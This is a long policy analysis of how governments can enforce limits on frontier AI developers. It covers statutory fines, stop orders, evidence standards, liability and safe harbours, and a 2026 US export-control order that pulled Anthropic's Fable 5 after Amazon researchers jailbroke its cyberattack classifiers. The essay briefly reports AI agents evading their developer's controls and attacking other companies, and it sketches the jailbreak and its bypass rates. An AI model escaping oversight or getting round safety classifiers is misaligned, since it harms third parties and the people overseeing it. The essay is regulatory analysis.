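Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing. That averages about $185 million a day, or $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic takes in revenue equal to the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 in about eight minutes, and to New York's $3 million fine in about 23 minutes. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine of $1 million a day would equal about half a percent of its daily revenue.

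The developer in the first worked example stood to gain $200 million by breaking a training limit. If SB 53 contained such a limit, its fines would not deter that developer even if it were certain to be caught, because they would exceed the gain only after more than 200 separate violations. A company may also lose customers or staff over a violation, but the statute does not control those losses.

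Legislators considered much larger penalties. An analysis from the California State Assembly says amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's amendments also cut its maximums tenfold, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes an earlier California bill that tied fines to the cost of the computation, at up to 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a training run costing $1 billion, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million. These fines would also have grown as new generations of models cost more to train, whereas a fixed fine becomes smaller relative to training costs.

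Only the EU's fine is large for a company of this size. The European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes changes made up to July 27, 2026, still caps it at 3 percent of turnover. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, so the maximum would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. But the Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which lowers the maximum for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion at an annual rate. The maximum fine based on that would be $168 million, less than the company's current daily revenue.

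### Orders to stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce use a four-step procedure to suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds that there is no time.
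2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To extend the suspension, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on new findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until then no court can touch the provisional order, except on constitutional grounds.

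Suspending a developer's activity until it complies is compellence, and the bill provides much of what Schelling thought compellence needs. Every order must include a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. He also can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed. These rules give the developer some assurance that complying will end the suspension.

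An order would also cover any version of the model that the developer makes by further reinforcement learning, and later models trained largely on its outputs. The developer could not easily get round a ban by calling the next stage of training an update. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could argue that an order cannot cover a run still below that figure. If McCandlish is right that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, no order could have named them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the regulator could raise the cutoff but not lower it.

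At $10 million a day, defying an order for 90 days could cost a company $900 million, far more than the $200 million gain in the worked example. But the daily penalty is only about 5 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, and leaders who thought they were about to automate AI research might pay it. The bill's other sanctions would be harder to treat as a business expense. A court must issue an injunction once the government shows a violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs someone else to do so faces up to 10 years in prison.

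Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut off a running model. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, the Homeland Security secretary would decide when to use the shutoff. Possible triggers include a model's attempts to evade shutdown, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Mowshowitz puts the maximum fine at around $20 million a day and calls it "highly affordable" for a company whose alternative is to stop serving its model. He thinks the court injunctions matter more. The bill covers models in use, so it would do little about one still in training.

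Anthropic has drafted a bill, which Politico published in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

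According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal official could halt a model's development or use. A company that ignored the judge's order would be in contempt of court. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, Amodei had also wanted the blocking power to cover automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. The reported list omits this danger, the one most closely tied to training.

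Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. In an earlier statement on Capitol Releases, he described the act as the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though with flaws.

### Proving an imminent catastrophe

Both bills require the government to justify stopping a model, but to different people. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define adequate, and the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary picked. If the case goes to court, the judge can overturn a final order only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judge would therefore review the Secretary's reasoning rather than decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to persuade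 a judge before it can stop a model.

To enforce either bill, the government would have to prove a claim about an event that has never happened, whereas a cap on computation would only require it to prove how many operations the developer used. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

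Suppose the department's experts put the chance of such an incident in the next year at 5 percent, and the company's experts put it at 0.1 percent. A judge who asked whether the catastrophe was more likely than not would side with the company on either estimate. The government might win if the judge instead asked whether a material risk was more likely than not. But the judge would first have to decide whether 5 percent is material and then which experts to believe, and neither the statute nor any track record would settle those questions.

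"Imminent" is unclear as well. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A model that could already help someone build a weapon arguably poses a present risk, even if nobody is likely to use it that way for years. A developer would reply that the harm itself has to be close. The Secretary could stop many models under the first reading but hardly any under the second.

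In the July breach, OpenAI's agents evaded their developer's controls and attacked other companies, which are two of the dangers the bills name. But they killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. In a case like this, the government could argue that the next escape might be far worse, and the company could answer that it had fixed the flaw and shut down the model.

The FRONTIER Act contains a partial remedy. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, the department must apply them before making a full finding. It could announce in advance, for example, that it will treat a certain result on a weapons test as strong evidence of imminent risk. Developers would then know what to avoid, and a judge could check the order against the published methods. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, and a provisional order can be issued without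 a technical assessment.

### How high the bar should be

How much evidence a government should need depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If stopping a model costs C, and the stop would prevent a catastrophe costing H that otherwise has probability P, then stopping is worthwhile when

P × H > C

Suppose a 45-day suspension costs $2 billion in lost sales and delayed research. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the suspension is worthwhile whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 2 percent. A court that required a probability above 50 percent would refuse many worthwhile suspensions. This is the main argument for a low probability threshold, and it grows stronger as the possible harm increases. For a harm of $1 billion, the minimum that qualifies under either bill, the suspension would cost more than it could save.

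People who want a high bar for evidence worry about abuse of power as well as errors. If officials need little evidence to use a safety power, they can use it to punish a company for its politics. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models in June. Amodei asked in June for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also acknowledged that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs.

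Both bills are meant to prevent abuse by making their own procedure the only one allowed. The FRONTIER Act binds even the President, and a developer could sue any official who bypassed its procedure. But this protection covers only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave another reason, such as export control, might avoid the evidence requirement.

Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, is a danger whether the standard of evidence is low or high. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. A leading developer could benefit if officials stopped its rivals on thin evidence. It could also benefit if a friendly regulator used a high standard to justify never stopping anyone. The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties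 on the largest developers, so it is unlikely to be used to shut out small competitors.

Mowshowitz is more worried about inaction. Before reading the FRONTIER Act, he warned that if the new under secretary for AI security had no interest in enforcing it, nobody else could, because the bill overrides state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) confirms that the override targets laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Mowshowitz overstates the problem somewhat, since the bill lets state attorneys general who opt in sue for the ordinary fines, but only the Secretary could issue a stop order.

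By this formula, a longer suspension should require more evidence. If 45 days cost $2 billion, 180 days might cost $8 billion, which would raise the break-even probability from 2 to 8 percent. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this pattern. It allows a quick provisional order based on a preliminary view but requires a full finding for anything longer. Under Anthropic's draft, as reported, every case goes to a judge first. This protects better against a hostile official but takes longer, and an escaped model may do its damage in the first few days.

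### The first European investigation

The summer's breaches are the first serious test of the EU's powers. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, convened the Commission's scientific panel on October 9, and the AI Office then asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission sent each company two requests and had their answers by November 24. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to know the number of incidents, which ones affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments.

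In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company over the breaches.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. Punto Informatico reported some lawyers' view that the Act covers only models already on sale. A Commission official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

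If the Act applies only after an escape, a developer has a reason to build stronger containment, but the Commission can't intervene while a dangerous run is still contained. If the Act covers risk assessment during research, a developer could violate it before anything goes wrong. The second theory gives the Commission more influence over training, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. In support of this theory, KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks connected with development.

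Enforcement would also be politically risky for the Commission. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so a large fine could bring retaliation. The companies know this, which makes the threat of a fine less credible. Opening a case and demanding documents is less risky, and that power may be more useful to the Commission than the 3 percent fine.

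### When a weak standard lowers safety

A safety standard can make a product less safe if the law puts it on only one of the companies involved. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a model that has a regulator and two kinds of company. A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

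1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies bargain over how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much safety to build in.
4. The specialist decides how much to add.
5. They share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety. If either has dropped out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, s₀ is the safety that the generalist builds in and s₁ is the final level. Revenue is r × s₁, and the generalist's share of it is δ. The two profits are

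generalist: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

specialist: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Suppose r is 2, both costs are 1 and the companies always split the revenue equally. Without regulation each company adds 0.5, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than it earns. The final level is 1, and each makes a profit of 0.75.

If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.9, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the law forces the specialist to make up the difference. The generalist then earns 0.9 without spending anything, which is better than 0.75. The specialist spends 0.81 to reach the minimum and keeps a profit of only 0.09, but that is still better than dropping out. The final safety level falls from 1 to 0.9. In this example, a minimum below 0.75 changes nothing, one between 0.75 and 1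 lowers safety, and one slightly above 1 raises it.

Standards for both companies can avoid the problem. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 1 and the specialist must raise the product's level to 2, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither would have invested that much alone, because half the extra revenue would have gone to the other, but the regulation commits them both. Laufer and colleagues also simulate one generalist with three specialists, and find that a minimum for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum for the generalist prevents this.

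The laws in the table avoid this mistake because they put their duties on frontier developers, which correspond to the generalist. The risk would return if Congress overrode the state laws and federal officials then failed to enforce the new federal law. The FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate businesses that use AI, and those rules might then be the only ones enforced.

The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and punish any shortfall, which nobody can yet do for frontier AI. It further assumes that the specialist can supply whatever safety the generalist left out. A company that makes medical software can add checks on an AI model's diagnoses, but it can't do anything about an AI model that escapes during its developer's own tests.

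### Liability after the harm

Liability penalizes a company after harm has occurred. Under ordinary tort law, people whom a company injures can sue it, and it has to compensate them if it failed to take reasonable care. Courts don't need a danger threshold agreed beforehand, because they look at what happened. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes, Amodei argued that AI legislation should leave this liability intact and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. But he rejected the view that liability alone is enough to ensure safety.

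A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of damages may not persuade it to take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a developer with $500 billion in assets plans a training run that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, and a precaution costing $20 billion would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But the company can lose at most its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It does better financially by skipping the precaution and risking bankruptcy.

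Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. Raising the damages doesn't help, because the company couldn't have paid the original amount. Shareholders have even less to fear, since they can lose only what they invested. In the worst cases, there might be no working court to hear the claim. Liability therefore deters moderate harms, such as the hacking of a customer, better than it deters the catastrophes that safety limits are meant to prevent.

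A penalty for skipping the precaution avoids this weakness because the government can collect it while the company is still solvent. A developer that was certain to be fined $25 billion for skipping a $20 billion precaution would take the precaution. But the law would have to specify the required precaution in advance, which again requires a standard that both sides can recognise.

The FRONTIER Act would treat the evaluators it licenses similarly. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, unless a victim proved wilful misconduct. But the regulator could revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator had approved a model that turned out to lack adequate safeguards, even if the model had not yet hurt anyone. An evaluating firm could not pay for a catastrophe either, so the threat of losing its licence is probably more effective than the threat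 of a lawsuit.

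## A government order without a published rule: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without using any of these statutes. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. No published rule specified which models needed permission or what safeguards would be enough. Fable became available again on July 1, but by then OpenAI was holding back its next model at the government's request.

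### From release to shutdown

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic considers the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled experts, so it gave Mythos only to selected organisations. Fable, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.

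Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 in a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

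Accounts of the next day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration on AI, said officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

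The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to let foreign nationals anywhere in the world access either model, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

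### The legal instrument

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters are quick to issue. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed this one and did not need to.

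The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

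The government also had to treat the use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to describe this as a release of technology. The government could reply that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

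### The government's reasons

Officials had reasons to worry about Mythos before Amazon called. National Security Agency (NSA) analysts had tested it inside the agency's classified systems and were stunned by its abilities, although they started with access an outside attacker would not have had. Officials had also learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company they suspected had ties to China. The White House told Axios it then threatened export controls. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off access without needing the threat.

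The administration then had the NSA review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient, according to Digital Today. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic and used export controls as a last resort. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

The best argument for the government's order is the need for speed. An attacker who learned of a serious jailbreak could use it the same day, whereas a government can restore a model it withdrew by mistake.

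It is less clear that this jailbreak was serious. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, but every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable barely hindered attackers who wanted to use this technique. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was far out of proportion. Lutnick's letter contained no technical findings.

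The evidence supports a brief emergency suspension better than it supports the order Lutnick issued, which applied "until further notice" and did not specify what would end it.

### Why Anthropic obeyed

As compellence, the order worked quickly. Hours of argument had not moved Anthropic, but it obeyed the letter in less than five hours.

In the deterrence condition, the probability of detection, p, was close to 1, because any customer abroad could check whether Fable still answered. The penalty, F, included criminal prosecution. The government could also keep up the pressure by doing nothing, much as Truman did when he withheld supplies from the French army. The order hurt the government somewhat, because the NSA lost access to Mythos, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Once And Future Fable #4*.

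Anthropic was also unusually easy to compel. It had filed to go public, so a fight with the government would have been expensive. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated its view that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. A developer that rejected that principle might have gone to court and kept its model running.

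The government gave Anthropic little assurance that cooperating would protect it from punishment. The company had told officials about the June 9 launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' source. Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval. An administration official countered that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. If a developer that consults the government can still lose its product within days, then q, the risk of being punished despite complying, is high and developers have less reason to consult.

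### Whether Anthropic could meet the demand

The order to cut off foreign users was easy to understand, but the demand to fix the jailbreak was unclear. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

Mowshowitz went further in thezvi's *AI #173* and called the fix impossible. The jailbreak, he said, amounted to giving Fable some code and asking it to fix the flaws. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both need to find it first. In his view, Anthropic's only options were to stop trying to block such requests or to take away much of Fable's ability to write code.

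He was right about the trade-off but wrong that nothing would satisfy the government. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The classifier is still far from impossible to bypass. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. But the 99 percent figure covers only Amazon's technique.

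The government lifted the controls on June 30. In his letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these conditions has a defined threshold for compliance. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models, help from its technical staff, and computing power.

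It is hard to tell how much the classifier mattered. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government had already let selected American organisations use Mythos again, even though it has fewer safeguards than Fable. A person familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios on June 15 that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix".

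Anthropic found a way to comply through 18 days of negotiation with the government, but neither side could have described it on June 12. Another company that trained the same classifier could not be sure of the same result, and the government could have asked for more.

Anthropic acknowledged the gap on both sides. It wrote that developers have no agreed standard for which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments have none for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

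- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. It might score high for ease, because an ordinary request was enough. Developers and governments would still have to agree on how to weigh one score against the other and what total justifies a shutdown.

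Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical features that concern it, using a temporary category that already exists in export law. Other developers would then at least know what to avoid.

### What other developers did next

An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. This worked as a rough threshold because every frontier developer knew of Mythos, but it did not specify what developers had to show to get approval. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. He considered its security concerns legitimate but expected it to refuse every request until it had a standard.

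OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the model as competitive with an early version of Mythos on a test of hacking ability. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer and objected that this should not become the norm. But it complied with what was formally only a request, and the general release followed on July 9.

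Anthropic's experience probably made that request more persuasive, but it was not the only influence. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable order.

The government was also asking companies to sign agreements letting CAISI examine new models before release. By late June, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed, and Meta was the only major American developer that had not. Officials pressed Meta by email, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, and Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon.

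These reviews are formally voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a system of early government access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But when a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

On July 3 the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that there would "not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. He argued in an interview reported in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* that an agency that required "a team of lawyers" for every release would slow the industry down. Mowshowitz replied in thezvi's *AI #176 Part 2* that the alternative was an opaque process that depended on the whims of those in power. Krishnan's worry about delay is reasonable,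 but delays had happened even without formal licences. Fable was unavailable for nearly three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks late.

On August 4 officials presented a framework for these reviews to leading companies, including Meta. The White House decided not to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A secret threshold can still guide the companies that know it, but a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said the framework covers "state-of-the-art" models that pose a "national-security risk" without clearly defining either term. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, although six AI and chip companies had by then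 signed a nonbinding accord at the White House.

### Training continued throughout

The June order restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train another. Ball observed at the time that development might even go faster while releases were frozen. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator quoted by thezvi, thought so too, because keeping a model from the public frees resources. Mowshowitz thought that delays slightly weakened the business case for new models, but not enough to make a company hold back. Curran also wrote during the shutdown that a more capable Mythos had already finished training, but he named no source. METR later published firmer evidence. Its dates show that one of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, so that run was probably under way while the order was in force.

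The order may have slowed Anthropic's research, because its foreign employees could not use Mythos 5 until June 26. Mowshowitz thinks the company had to fall back on weaker models to help build the next one. Export law may support restrictions on foreign employees better than it supported those on customers, because giving a foreign employee a model's weights probably does count as releasing technology. A government could disrupt a training run by barring a developer's foreign researchers from it. But whether the run stopped would depend on who worked on it, so a company with enough American staff could continue a dangerous one.

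A training run would also lack several things that made the order effective. Customers noticed within minutes that Fable was gone, but they cannot see whether a company is still training a model. Anthropic could switch Fable off completely and restore it a day after the controls ended, but a developer that halts a training run still has the partly trained model to work on.

Restricting releases can also make risk harder to see. A company that expects the government to hold back its best model may keep it for its own research, and the agents behind OpenAI's July breach were testing an unreleased model. The August framework addresses this only briefly. Companies submit models after training, when they are nearly ready for launch and up to 30 days beforehand, and their own employees' access is limited during the review.

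## Rewards for accepting limits

The Fable order took a product away from Anthropic. A government can instead reward only the developers that accept a limit. To do that, it needs evidence that a developer complied, rather than the evidence of a violation that a penalty requires.

Let R be the value of the reward, r the chance that a developer that keeps the limit receives it, and a the chance that a developer that breaks the limit collects it anyway. Keeping the limit pays when

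(r − a) × R > G

The developer in the first worked example stood to gain $200 million by breaking a limit. Suppose the government offers $250 million for keeping it and always pays developers that comply. If a violator has a 10 percent chance of collecting the reward too, the expected reward is $225 million higher for complying than for violating, so the developer does better by keeping the limit. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference is only $125 million, and the developer does better by breaking the limit and claiming the reward anyway.

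### Contracts and computing power

The US government's July 2025 AI plan relied on procurement, permits and export controls, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan used them to help American companies expand, but a government could attach safety conditions to any of them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by the philosopher Amanda Askell and others, suggested that governments, philanthropists and customers could use economic incentives in this way.

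An agency can write inspection rights into a contract without waiting for a new statute. The money matters less to the largest developers than it might to a smaller company. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a contract worth $200 million a year would equal about one day's revenue. Since Anthropic's ban from the Pentagon, developers also know that a contract can end for political reasons. That lowers r, because a company may accept the limit and still lose the work.

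A developer that is short of computing power may value chips, electricity permits and time on public computers more than cash. But rewarding restraint with these gives the developer more computing power, the main thing it needs for a larger training run.

The government could reserve the chips for safety research. Gan's 2026 economic model supports this, since moving computation from customers to safety research substantially lowered the chance of catastrophe, and public chips could replace some of the computation customers lost. An inspector would then have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable. The two can look alike, because a team studying how reinforcement learning produces misbehaviour has to do reinforcement learning.

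### Protection from lawsuits

Congress or a state legislature can create a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if the company meets stated conditions. Illinois's Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported in the spring of 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability when their models cause "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. According to a WIRED article reposted on SoylentNews, a developer would qualify if it had published reports on safety, security and transparency and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

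The condition is easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a report. It is also cheap to meet, and the protection could be worth billions. In the earlier example, a developer that could not pay for the catastrophe it risked had an expected loss of $5 billion. A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would save that developer money, but not if the shield already covered the loss. A reward for publishing reports could therefore make the company less careful. The bill would also protect a company from lawsuits over a hack that did $2 billion in damage, but not over one that did $500 million.

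Supporters see the shield as a fair exchange. OpenAI told WIRED that the bill focused on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, Dean Ball argued in 2025 that railways, electricity, telecommunications and the internet all became foundations of the economy, and that America limited the providers' liability for what their customers did with each. He said a company whose models contribute to work in almost every industry could not carry all that risk on its balance sheet. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile-phone towers to the list of technologies with liability waivers.

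These precedents support a narrower shield than the one in the Illinois bill, SB 3444. Ball would keep developers liable for their own misconduct. He thought, for example, that xAI should pay if a model escaped during internal testing and started to scam people. SB 3444 would shield developers from liability for critical harm caused by a model acting on its own, as long as they were not reckless. Vaccine makers also need a regulator's authorisation before they can sell anything, so the government already has a standard to which it can attach the waiver, while frontier AI has no equivalent.

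Amodei's view that compliance should not shield a company rules out this exchange. In the passage thezvi quotes from his November essay, Amodei favors dividing responsibility for harm according to fault. Ordinary negligence law already spares a company that was careful, so a shield mostly helps one that was careless but not reckless. Supporters of a shield could reply that no court has decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and that even a careful developer would give something up to avoid finding out at trial. That is a good reason to define reasonable care in advance, but not to accept a published report as a substitute.

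Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told WIRED that the Illinois bill had little chance of passing and that 90 percent of people his group polled in the state opposed exempting AI companies from liability. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would instead make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. If the draft became law, developers would value protection from lawsuits more, and Congress could ask for more in return.

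### Overriding state laws

Only Congress can offer preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Developers value it because they would follow one set of rules instead of up to fifty. After Anthropic's draft bill leaked, Anthony Cimino, the head of the company's federal affairs team, defended preemption in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Congress should override state AI safety laws only narrowly and in return for a very strong federal standard. He cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents, and said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not restrain regulation.

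Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard. In his November essay, Amodei took a firmer position than the draft and called for a federal law that mainly sets minimum requirements and lets states go further in most areas.

Preemption is a poor reward for individual good behaviour, because every developer receives it as soon as the law passes, including those that later do the minimum. In the formula, r and a are both 1, so preemption gives a company no reason to comply. It wins the industry's support for a bill, but compliance then depends on the bill's penalties. Congress also grants the benefit in advance and would need another statute to withdraw it.

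Congress could avoid this problem by exempting a developer from certain state rules only while the developer holds a favourable report from an independent auditor. The FRONTIER Act would already require audits, and OpenAI has endorsed that part of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Permission to slow down together

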